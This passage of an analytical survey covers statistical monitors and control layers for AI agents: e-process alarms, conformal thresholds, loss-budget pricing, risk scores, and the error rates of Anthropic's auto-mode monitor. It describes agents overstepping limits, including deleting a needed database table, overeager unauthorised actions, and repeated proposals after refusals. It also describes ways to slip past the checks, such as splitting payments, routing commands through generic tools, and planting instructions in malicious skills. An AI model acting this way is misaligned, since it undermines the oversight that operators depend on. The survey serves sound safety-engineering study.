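The paper's guardrail limits the increase in the log-odds of harm, which fits the audit rule poorly. If the limit allowed the odds to triple, the guardrail would block an action that raised the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 4 in a million, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 74%. For harms of equal size, the second action is far worse because it adds 24 percentage points of risk. An operator would need a separate limit on the absolute increase in probability, adjusted for the size of the loss.

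The main theorem in the 2026 paper gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a Predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were 1 in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, but their argument is theoretical and they give no measured values for either number.

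The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by limited data or computing power, attacks through malicious instructions, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Anyone who used the Predictor to decide which agent actions to audit would still have to deal with all three.

Scientist AI is still far from being a tested monitor. The 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm, and it doesn't test whether the Predictor could match the abilities of ordinary language models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments committed C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026, partly for computing infrastructure. According to Be Giant's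 *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the system will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

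## E-valuator and alarms that are checked after every step

The guarantee for Bengio and colleagues' dependent-data bound covers every step of a run at once. Most statistical tests lack such a guarantee. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator checks it once, at a point fixed in advance. Each further check adds another chance of a false alarm, which is why the monitor in the first section flagged 39% of harmless runs despite a false-alarm rate of 1% per action.

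That figure assumed independent errors. When each check reuses most of the evidence from the one before, the errors overlap and the increase is usually smaller, though it can still be large. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell whether an automated judge has changed, applied a common rolling test to data streams in which nothing had changed. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process, a type of test designed for continuous checking, raised them on about 3%.

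Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply an e-process to the runs of AI agents. Their design needs a verifier, a monitor that scores each step, typically with an estimate of the probability that the run will succeed. After every step, E-valuator computes

ratio = probability of the scores so far if the run will fail / probability of the same scores if it will succeed

and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a limit.

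Suppose an invented verifier rates each step "good" or "poor". It rates 10% of steps as poor in runs that succeed and 40% in runs that fail, independently from step to step. The ratio starts at 1. Each poor rating multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each good rating by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. After the ratings poor, poor, good and poor, it is 4 × 4 × 2/3 × 4, or about 43. (The independence only simplifies the arithmetic. E-valuator allows each score to depend on the earlier ones.)

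### Why the limit is 1/α

Let α be the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept for a whole run. The limit follows from how the ratio behaves in runs that succeed. In the example, a step in such a run multiplies the ratio by an average of

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1

The average is 1 for any verifier. If p₁(s) and p₀(s) are the probabilities of the next score s in successful and failing runs, given the scores so far, the average multiplier in a successful run is

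Σ p₁(s) × p₀(s)/p₁(s) = Σ p₀(s) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. Choosing when to stop can't raise the gambler's average outcome above $1. Suppose many such gamblers each stop on reaching 1/α dollars, and a share q of them get there. Those gamblers finish with at least 1/α dollars each and nobody finishes below zero, so the average across all of them is at least q/α dollars. Since the average is at most $1, q is at most α.

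This result is Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues also use. With α = 5%, the limit is 20, and at most 5% of successful runs will ever reach it, no matter how long they last or how often the operator checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts this with the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, which requires choosing the sample size beforehand.

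With the invented verifier and runs of ten steps, the ratio reaches 20 in 1.8% of successful runs and 64% of failing ones. An operator who instead raised an alarm at the first poor rating would flag 65% of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues cite a proof that no other e-process grows faster in failing runs, when growth is measured by the average logarithm. That makes the ratio a good choice for early alarms if the probabilities in it are right.

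### Estimating the ratio from past runs

Nobody knows those probabilities in advance, so E-valuator learns the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. For each step number, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the scores so far. It then recovers the ratio from Bayes' rule:

ratio = posterior odds of failure / prior odds of failure

If 30% of the past runs failed and the regression gives the current run a 60% chance of failing, the ratio is (60/40)/(30/70) = 3.5. Dividing by 30/70 removes the base rate, which the regression's estimate already includes. The Belief at Risk filter doesn't make this correction.

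An estimated ratio can grow on average even in successful runs, in which case a limit of 1/α no longer controls the false-alarm rate. E-valuator therefore sets its limit using the highest ratio from each run in a separate group of successful runs. DreamGuard sets its threshold similarly, but its guarantee holds only on average over the safe runs an operator might collect. E-valuator's stricter limit keeps the false-alarm rate below α unless the operator has collected an unrepresentative group, which happens with probability at most δ.

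For an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%. Their formula then requires at least 116 successful runs to set the limit. With the same 9-to-1 split, a rate of 1% would require 765 runs, and a rate of 0.1% about 10,200. With fewer runs than the minimum, the limit becomes infinite and E-valuator never raises an alarm.

### Tests on mathematics and question answering

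The experiments cover three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three sets of questions (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, worked on three of the sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step through the other three. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. Sadhuka and colleagues used 20% of the runs to fit each method and 80% to test it, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

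They compared E-valuator with four simpler rules. Two of them flag a run when its probability of success falls below α, using either the verifier's own figure or a recalibrated one. Another sets a single threshold on the verifier's score with the same statistical guarantee as E-valuator. "Randomised Ville" uses the estimated ratio with the theoretical limit 1/α, lowered by a random factor at the last step. On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the results were:

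| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own probability | 60% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Randomised Ville | 41% | 84% | 2.0 |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| Single threshold with guarantee | 12% | 36% | 3.0 |

Among the methods that kept to the permitted false-alarm rate, E-valuator caught the most failures, or tied for the most, on all six datasets. An alarm from the single threshold was slightly stronger evidence of failure, but that method missed nearly two thirds of the failing runs. Few operators could tolerate a false-alarm rate of 31%, so this comparison doesn't settle which method is better for rare events.

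E-valuator also raised alarms earlier than the other methods. On MATH, with a permitted rate of 30%, it flagged failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. By stopping flagged runs, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, which may mean that the verifier was partly detecting hard problems.

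In these tests, a run counts as a failure if its final answer is wrong. None of them involves harm, and Sadhuka and colleagues mention the early detection of harmful runs only as a possible use. A successful run can easily be harmful, for instance when an agent completes its task by deleting a colleague's files. Training a version to detect harm would also require examples of harmful runs. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, the few hundred labelled runs that were enough in these tests would often contain none.

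### From the ratio to a probability

The ratio is what statisticians call a Bayes factor. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, define it as the factor by which the data change the odds of one hypothesis against another. It takes the place of the likelihood ratio in the first section's odds form of Bayes' rule, with a whole sequence of scores as the evidence. The same alarm can therefore mean very different things in different settings:

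| Share of runs that fail | Probability of failure at a ratio of 20 | At a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% | 98% |

Every alarm in the middle column has a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 5%. An operator who knows only that rate can't tell whether an alarm is probably right or almost certainly wrong.

An operator deciding when to audit could derive the limit from costs instead of choosing α. In the first section's example, a $50 audit is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.31%. If the ratio compared harmful runs with harmless ones and 1 run in 1,000 were harmful, the limit would be 3.1. This corresponds to α = 32%, which is high for a false-alarm rate but minimises cost. If 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, the limit would be 31 and α would be 3.2%.

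An example by Sadhuka and colleagues shows how far the two criteria can diverge. A verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. An operator who flags every run with less than a 1% chance of success flags about half of all successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as proof that accurate probabilities don't control the false-alarm rate. But 99.5% of the flagged runs fail, so an operator who audits them will rarely audit a successful one.

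### Whether repeated looking needs a correction

Many Bayesians hold that checking the data repeatedly does no harm. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace this claim to the 1950s and 1960s and distinguish its meanings.

One meaning is that the posterior doesn't depend on why the observer stopped. A stopping rule uses only the data seen so far, so given those data, the decision to stop has probability 1 under both hypotheses and cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who reports a Bayes factor cannot mislead readers by hiding when they chose to stop.

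Another meaning is that the probabilities stay accurate. Every sequence of scores with a ratio of 20 is 20 times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one, so the same is true of all those sequences together, whatever rule decided when to stop. Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, each of which continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample reached 25 observations. The calculated odds matched the observed odds as closely as with a fixed sample size.

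de Heide and Grünwald accept that result but point out that Rouder drew the simulated truths from the same prior that he used in the analysis. In practice, many people choose a prior for convenience. An operator might assume that obvious and subtle failures are equally common, in which case the posterior would be right on average over such a mixture. If nearly all failures in the actual deployment were subtle, it could be badly wrong, and stopping at a convenient moment could make the error worse. Only someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs, they argue, can ignore the stopping rule altogether.

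The alternative is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm when a stated null hypothesis is true, in this case that the run will succeed. Ville's inequality guarantees this limit without requiring a prior probability of failure. Suppose an operator believes that 30% of runs fail, but only 3% do. At a ratio of 20, the operator will calculate a 90% probability of failure, but the correct probability is 38%. The false-alarm rate at that threshold will still be at most 5%.

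The effect of an incorrect score distribution depends on which distribution is wrong. If it is the one for failing runs, the guarantee still holds, because the probabilities in the numerator still add up to 1. But the posterior will be wrong, and the test may miss most failures. In the ten-step example, if failing runs received poor ratings on 20% of steps instead of 40%, the share of them flagged would fall from 64% to 14%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a valid e-process can have no power to detect anything.

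Both approaches depend on an accurate estimate of how the verifier scores successful runs. Suppose an update leaves the agent's success rate unchanged but gives it an unfamiliar style, so that the verifier now rates 20% of steps in successful runs as poor, up from 10%. The false-alarm rate over ten steps rises from 1.8% to 14%, above the 5% limit, and any posterior calculated from the old ratio overstates the risk.

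Estimation errors alone can break the false-alarm guarantee. Randomised Ville exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on four of the six datasets. E-valuator corrects for such errors by setting its limit from data instead of using 1/α, but the estimated ratio may still not be accurate enough to use as a Bayes factor. An operator who wants a posterior can instead multiply the prior odds by the alarm's measured likelihood ratio, as in the HotpotQA table.

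The data-based limit does not protect against drift, because it assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this assumption hard to justify once users, tools and models change, and suggests suspending old guarantees after a detected shift until new data can support them. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) instead requires the false-alarm limit to hold for every process that a model allows. Such a monitor could tolerate changes within the allowed range, but a wider range makes real failures harder to distinguish from allowed behaviour.

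### Comparison with a single threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, ask whether the benefit of using E-valuator's ratio justifies the added complexity. Their own monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold from labelled examples in two ways. One controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible samples, and the other, which is stricter, controls it with high probability. They compared both versions with E-valuator, which they ran with either the theoretical limit of 1/α or the data-based limit.

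On MATH, the verifier scored solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, a small open model that solved 26%. Only E-valuator with the theoretical limit exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate, on Mistral's solutions at permitted rates of 5% and 10%. The data-based version of E-valuator caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter single threshold.

These results are less favourable to E-valuator than those of Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a single threshold caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator on HotpotQA. A likely reason is the quality of the verifier used by Schirmer and colleagues, which caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate near 30%. When a single score is that informative, earlier scores add less. When the signal was instead the model's own confidence in its words, which takes less compute,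 every method caught only about half of the wrong solutions.

The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. However, Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that a method catches, so a method that catches difficult cases late in a run has a longer average delay than one that misses them. E-valuator's longer delay therefore partly reflects its extra detections.

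Two other tests used harmful text. On FineHarm, a set of individual replies, the single thresholds caught the most harmful outputs, and detection was close to 100% with a verifier trained for the task. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, E-valuator's data-based version did best, but detection stayed below 80%. Both datasets are more relevant to harm than mathematics problems are, but neither contains an agent's actions.

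A single threshold can also limit the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate, which may matter more when one missed action could be ruinous. Schirmer and colleagues say that E-valuator cannot do this, but Sadhuka and colleagues suggest doing it by swapping the two hypotheses. The main obstacle is getting the examples of harmful runs that limiting misses requires. Under Schirmer and colleagues' more lenient formula, a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful runs, and the monitor would have to catch all 19. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many would mean checking about 19,000 runs.

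### ToolChain-CRC's alarm for tool use

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply related methods to agents that look up documents and call tools. Their argument is that a sound-looking final answer can hide an earlier failure, such as a search that returned the wrong document. Each step receives a risk score S between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)(1 − S₃)…

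Ten steps with a score of 5% each therefore give a run score of 40%. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold and intervenes in the others, for example by searching again or asking a person. It uses past runs to set the threshold so that the share of runs that are accepted despite containing a failure stays below a target, which was 8% in most of the tests.

A separate alarm can stop a run, or a series of runs, early. It keeps a running product that rises after failures and falls after successes, with factors chosen so that the product does not grow on average while the failure rate is acceptable. For a target of 8%, it can multiply by 3.79 after a failure and by 0.76 after a success, since 0.08 × 3.79 + 0.92 × 0.76 is about 1. If the failure rate is acceptable, an alarm set to go off when the product reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so, by Ville's inequality.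 Three failures in a row at the start would trigger it.

The formula for this alarm uses actual failures, but the system has only risk scores while the agent is working. An operator without immediate labels would have to use the scores instead, and the guarantee would then cover the scores rather than the failures. Opoku and Banahene report no separate results for the alarm, so their experiments don't show how early it warns or how often it is wrong.

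The acceptance rule has been tested more fully, in simulations and in a working loop that searched public text and called a simple counting tool. None of the tests used a production language-model agent. After the tasks in the working loop became harder, accepted failures made up 35.5% of runs when the rule used only the final answer, and 5.5% under ToolChain-CRC.

That improvement came mostly from accepting few runs. ToolChain-CRC intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks and accepted the other 13.6%. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all these tasks, so about 40% of the accepted runs contained a failure. An operator who took the 8% target as the risk in an accepted run would greatly underestimate that risk. The rule that considered only the final answer did worse, with failures in about 81% of the runs it accepted.

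ToolChain-CRC also estimates how much drift could weaken its guarantee. In one simulated test, the median estimate was 67.5 percentage points, far larger than the 8% target itself. Accepted failures made up only 0.3% of runs, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene treat a large estimate as a warning to collect new data or send more cases to people, which in this test would have meant auditing almost everything.

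## The Actuarial Action Interface, which charges each action to a loss budget

E-valuator and ToolChain-CRC can warn that a run is going wrong. An operator also needs to know how much the next action could lose, how much the agent has already put at risk, and what to do with an action that is too risky to allow. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies ideas from insurance to these questions. Its Actuarial Action Interface is a software layer between an agent and its tools. The layer gives each action a price meant to cover the loss the action might cause, and deducts that price from a fixed reserve. If the price exceeds what remains in the reserve, the layer carries out a safer substitute.

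The design isn't Bayesian. It has no prior, and its pricing method does not learn from losses during deployment.

### Seven classes and their substitutes

The layer first assigns the action to one of seven classes based on the tool's technical specification, not the agent's description of the action.

| Class | Example | If the price exceeds the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an order | Free, so always allowed |
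| Adding data | Insert a row | Free, so always allowed |
| Small payment | Coupon below a cap | Free, so always allowed |
| Changing data | Update a row | Record the change without making it |
| Destroying data | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Refund above the cap | Draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pause and pass the request to a person |

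A payment that also binds an outside party counts as an external commitment, because the operator can't undo it alone. The cap on small payments doesn't depend on the size of the reserve, so a bigger budget cannot make a large refund free.

The free classes leave some steps that lead to a loss unpriced. In the first section's example of the leaked customer list, only the final email would have a price. Chen gives reading a separate budget for privacy review but does not price privacy losses.

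### From a price to a decision

The price has two parts:

price = estimated extra loss + safety margin

The extra loss is the loss if the agent takes the action minus the loss if the layer carries out the substitute. If a refund would lose $100 on average to fraud, and leaving it as a draft would lose $20 in customer goodwill, the extra loss is $80. The layer estimates this figure by simulating what might follow. The margin typically comes from conformal prediction, which makes it large enough to have covered a chosen share of past errors.

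Suppose an agent has a reserve of 500 and proposes three large refunds priced at 120, 200 and 250. The first two go through and leave 180. The third exceeds that, so it becomes a draft for human approval. If the agent had proposed the 250 refund first and the 120 refund second, both would have gone through, and the 200 refund would have become the draft.

Unlike the cost-based audit rule, this trigger sends the third refund to a person because of what the agent spent earlier, whether or not a review is worth its cost. The layer also deducts the full price of each action from the reserve and returns none of it if the action turns out to be harmless, so an agent that keeps taking priced actions will eventually exhaust the reserve, however well it behaves.

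The agent never holds the credentials for the tools. When the layer approves an action, it sets the price aside immediately, so two agents sharing a reserve can't spend the same money. It then issues a token that works only for that exact action and only while the relevant data stay the same. If a request is too garbled to identify, the layer lists up to five actions it could refer to and records the highest of their prices. The same inputs should produce the same decision, which would let an auditor replay a disputed run. Chen has tested the components for this property but not yet the complete system.

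### What the coverage guarantee assumes

Chen's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent's total extra loss never exceeds the total price charged. Since that total must fit within the reserve, the loss stays within it too. The argument requires each approved action's extra loss to stay within its price with probability at least 1 − αₛ, given everything that happened before. If the αₛ values sum to at most α, the chance that any price is too low is at most α. With α = 5% spread evenly over 50 actions, each price must cover its action's extra loss with probability at least 99.9%.

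The coverage that Chen's argument assumes is hard to achieve. A conformal margin at the 99.9% level requires at least 999 past actions with known losses. Ordinary conformal prediction also guarantees coverage only on average, while Chen's argument requires it in every situation the agent reaches. Actions with low estimated losses fit the reserve more easily, so the approved actions will tend to include those whose losses the layer has underestimated. Chen had not yet checked the assumption on held-out data.

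Even if the assumption holds, it limits how often a loss exceeds its price but not by how much. Suppose an action has a 0.05% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. A price of zero would cover the loss 99.95% of the time and satisfy the condition, although the expected loss is $500. Chen's pricing method may charge more than this minimum, but the guarantee doesn't require it to.

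### Where a Bayesian estimate could enter

A monitor's posterior probability of harm, p, could be used to calculate the first part of the price. If a harmful action causes a loss of L and the substitute causes none, the expected extra loss is pL. For the $20,000 action in the first section, that is $180 if the monitor flags it and about 20 cents if not. Routine actions would use little of the reserve, leaving more for suspicious ones. Chen did not test this combination.

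The expected loss, pL, is $180 for a flagged action with a 0.9% probability of causing a $20,000 loss, which would not cover the loss if it occurred. With αₛ at 0.1%, the coverage condition would require a price of the full $20,000 for that action, while an unflagged action, with a 0.001% probability of harm, could be free. An operator would therefore use pL to decide whether an audit is worthwhile, and the coverage price to protect the reserve. The coverage price jumps from zero to $20,000 as p crosses 0.1%, so a small error in the posterior could change it greatly.

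The framework could also use a Bayesian estimate based on the agent's record. Chen compares the framework to credibility theory, in which an insurer blends a standard rate with a client's own claims and gives the claims more weight as they accumulate. The Beta trust score weights an agent's record in the same way. Starting from a flat prior, after n actions it gives the agent's observed success rate a weight of n/(n + 2) and the prior mean of 1/2 the rest. Chen's layer logs the gap between prices and actual losses, but Chen leaves the use of that gap to adjust prices to later work.

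### Tests in four settings

Chen measured how much reserve the layer needed to release half of the agent's "authority", meaning half of the risky actions the agent proposed. In most settings, Chen weighted these actions by class and size.

| Setting | Data | Average cost of all priced actions | Reserve that released half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Five scenarios in a simulator | 520 | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 recorded runs | 400 | 576 |
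| Airline | 30 recorded runs | 1,032 | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 replayed runs | 9,602 | 6,457 |

The shop and airline runs are old GPT-4o records from a public benchmark, τ-bench. Chen passed their tool calls through the layer without simulating how the customers or the agent would have reacted to a refusal. The database runs use proposals that three language models made without restrictions, which Chen replayed under different reserves. (Chen also states in one passage that the database setting never reached half within the tested reserves, but the reported maximum release of 55% supports the figure in the table.)

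The refund simulator gives the clearest evidence that pricing is useful, partly because it also counts refusals of legitimate requests as losses. Without controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed payment limit released 75% of authority and lost $287, while the layer with a reserve of 700 released 77% and lost $147. With a reserve of 1,000, the layer released all authority and lost as much as the run without controls. The simulator uses five invented scenarios, so it can't establish how large the benefit would be in a real business.

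In the live test, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini worked on a real Postgres database, with assigned values for the losses. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up old rows. Chen ran each model on each task five times. With a reserve of 500, the layer prevented all losses in the 30 runs, although a call to the model failed in one of them. A rule that blocked all changes would have done as well, because each harmful change had an assigned loss of more than 5,700, well above the reserve.

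With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the needed table in all five runs, losing $1,350 each time, while DeepSeek deleted it in two. The layer could not distinguish a mistaken deletion from a justified one, and it allowed what the reserve could cover. A good posterior might reduce this weakness. After a first refusal, the models made between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals on average, and the model that persisted most on one task persisted least on the other.

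Chen attributes the 22-fold range in the table to how hard the worst actions in each setting are to undo. The live test suggests that a safety margin is another cause. Deleting the database table typically used 6,402 of the reserve for a loss of 1,350, and cleaning up rows used 5,752 for a loss of 700. Both charges exceed the loss by 5,052, as they would if the layer had added the same margin to each. If so, the margin makes up about 80% to 90% of these charges, and better calibration data might reduce the reserve the database needs without making any action easier to undo.

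### Splitting one payment into many

An agent could try to avoid the charge by dividing a payment into smaller ones. In an early version of the layer, a $500 refund cost 675 and didn't fit a reserve of 500, but ten $50 coupons were free. The revised version prices the running total instead, at

1.5 × (total − 50)

for totals above $50. The first coupon is still free, but each of the other nine adds 75, so ten coupons cost 675, the same as the refund. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a general version of this result. It holds within one "underwriting boundary", the group of actions that share a running total. That companion paper also contains the proofs that the extra loss is well defined and that irreversible actions need a higher price.

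Equal prices alone don't stop the agent, because a reserve of 500 covers seven coupons, worth $350. Chen therefore has the layer price the whole bundle before releasing any of it. This works when the bundle is known in advance, but an agent that requests one coupon at a time might still get the $350.

The early version also charged only 230 for deleting a table if the agent sent the command through a general-purpose tool, compared with 1,000 by the normal route. The revised layer reads the command inside the request, though Chen tested this only on a few database commands. An operator may also have reasons to cheat, and Chen's *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* analyses five ways to do so. The original framework blocks two of them, splitting actions and choosing the substitute after seeing the price.

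### Weighted scores in AURA and ClawSentry

Pricing in money requires an estimate of losses, which many operators lack. A simpler approach is to rate an action on several scales and combine the ratings. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, have a language model rate an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility, with optional corrections by a person. The score is a weighted average:

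score = 100 × Σ(weight × rating) / Σ(weights)

The sample policy for the Actuarial Action Interface approves actions that score below 30, adds safeguards such as a confirmation step between 30 and 60, and escalates the rest to a person. The paper's only case is an illustrative one, in which an agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted website. The submission scores 58, so the agent first confirms the email address and verifies the user's identity. The paper includes no benchmark results, so there are no measured false-alarm or miss rates.

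An average can hide a single severe danger. Suppose an action gets the highest rating, 1, for irreversibility and 0.05 on four other dimensions, all weighted equally. Its score is 24, and the sample policy approves it. AURA's optional measure of how unevenly the risk is spread would be 76 out of 100 here, but the sample policy does not use it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, avoid part of this problem by taking a maximum. Their strictest settings compute

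base = 0.40 × max(tool, target, command) + 0.25 × session + 0.15 × trust

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × injection/3)

The first three ratings cover the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. Since they often describe the same effect, adding them would count it more than once. The session rating reflects recent risky behaviour, the trust rating is higher for less trusted agents, and the injection rating reflects signs that somebody has planted instructions for the agent to follow. If the highest of the first three ratings is 2 and the last three are zero, the score is 0.80, or "medium". Increasing the injection rating to 3 raises the score to 1.36, or "high".

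The score helps decide how closely ClawSentry examines an action. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. A language model reviews uncertain ones, and an investigating agent that can read files but not change anything handles the few that remain. The language model can raise the risk level freely but needs specific evidence about the action to lower it. In one test, 1,036 of 8,310 events reached the language model and 114 reached the investigator, for a total of 13.8 model reviews per 100 events.

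Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry mainly against malicious skills. On the 155 cases of the SkillsSafety benchmark, attacks succeeded 9% to 15% of the time against five agents protected by ClawSentry, compared with published rates of 34% to 50% for the same agents without protection. The protected agents also completed 5 to 15 percentage points fewer of the legitimate tasks in these cases. When the skills and tasks were all harmless, the agents completed 98.7% of the tasks. Nobody had adapted the attacks to ClawSentry, so an attacker who knew how it worked might succeed more often.

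Wang and colleagues report no test without the weighted score, so these results don't show how much the score contributes. ClawSentry also reviews each skill before its first use, and removing this review raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 23.7% in a smaller test. It also remembers blocked actions in case the agent tries them again in another form, and removing this memory raised the rate from 12.7% to 19.3%.

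### Why a score is not a probability

AURA's score of 58 doesn't mean a 58% chance of harm, because its designers chose the scales and weights without fitting them to observed harm, and the formula contains no base rate. ClawSentry's scores can exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities either.

Treating a score as a probability can badly distort an audit decision. Suppose an audit costs $50 and averts 80% of the loss. If an operator used a score of 0.58 as the probability in the cost-based rule, the rule would call for an audit whenever an action could lose more than about $108. If only 1 in 1,000 actions with that score were harmful, the correct threshold would be $62,500. The operator might also count severity twice, because AURA's score already includes reversibility and the rule multiplies the probability by the size of the loss.

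A system can make good decisions to allow or block actions without estimating their risk accurately. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines 170 rules with an optional language-model judge. On Yang's own set of 300 scenarios, the rules reached the correct verdict 95.0% of the time but assigned the correct risk level only 73.7%.

To calibrate a score, an operator would audit a sample of actions at each level, including low ones, and count how many were harmful. If 6 of 2,000 audited actions scoring between 50 and 60 were harmful, the audit rule would use 0.3% as the estimated probability of harm for that band. Logistic regression could fit a smooth curve through the bands, so that each band needed fewer examples.

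Converting a yes-or-no verdict into a probability requires only the verdict's error rates and a base rate. In a separate test of ClawSentry's review of new skills, one language model flagged all 48 malicious packages and 4 of 53 harmless ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13. If 1 package in 1,000 were malicious, a flagged package would have about a 1.3% probability of being malicious.

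## Error rates of monitors that AI developers use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for monitors that check their coding agents' actions. These rates make it possible to estimate how informative a monitor's flag is in everyday use. Both companies measured how often the monitors interrupt real work by their own staff. Most of their harmful test cases are synthetic, because agents seldom attempt anything dangerous in ordinary sessions.

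### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action. Previously, the agent asked users for permission, and they accepted 93% of requests.

Auto mode checks individual actions before they take effect. It allows actions that only read data, as well as edits to project files, which the user can usually undo. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), which judges whether the user authorised them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that favours blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision.

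When the system blocks an action, it gives the reason to the agent rather than calling in a person, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

| Test cases | Number | Error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
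| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, although the agent is trying to help. The 52 examples come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the monitor also misses those more often, its true miss rate is above 17%. Anthropic also used these examples to tune the first stage and to decide what information the model receives, so the monitor may do worse on new cases.

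Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 tool calls were harmless. If it assumed so, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct, in which case the true false-alarm rate is lower than 0.4%. The sample would then also put an upper limit on the base rate of harmful actions. If all 40 blocks were correct and the monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, about 48 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, or roughly 1 in 200.

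### What a block is worth

With a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a block has a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.004, or about 208. A flag from the first stage alone has a ratio of about 11. The second stage blocks 89% of the harmful actions that the first stage flags and 4.7% of the harmless ones, which multiplies the ratio by about 19.

The miss rate is uncertain because there were only 52 harmful cases. The monitor missed nine and caught 43. Starting from a flat prior, these counts give a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 44, which has 95% of its probability between 9.4% and 29.8%. The ranges in the table are calculated from those two limits.

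| Base rate | Probability that a blocked action is harmful | Range | Probability that an allowed action is harmful | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 64% to 70% | 1 in 580 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 15% to 18% | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 10,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.18% to 0.23% | 1 in 590,000 | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 1.1 million |

The small sample leaves the catch rate uncertain, between about 70% and 91%, but this hardly changes the probability that a block is correct. Uncertainty in the false-alarm rate matters more. Forty false alarms in 10,000 actions are consistent with a rate from about 0.29% to 0.54%. If 1 in 1,000 actions should be blocked, the probability that a block is correct falls from 22% to 13% across that range.

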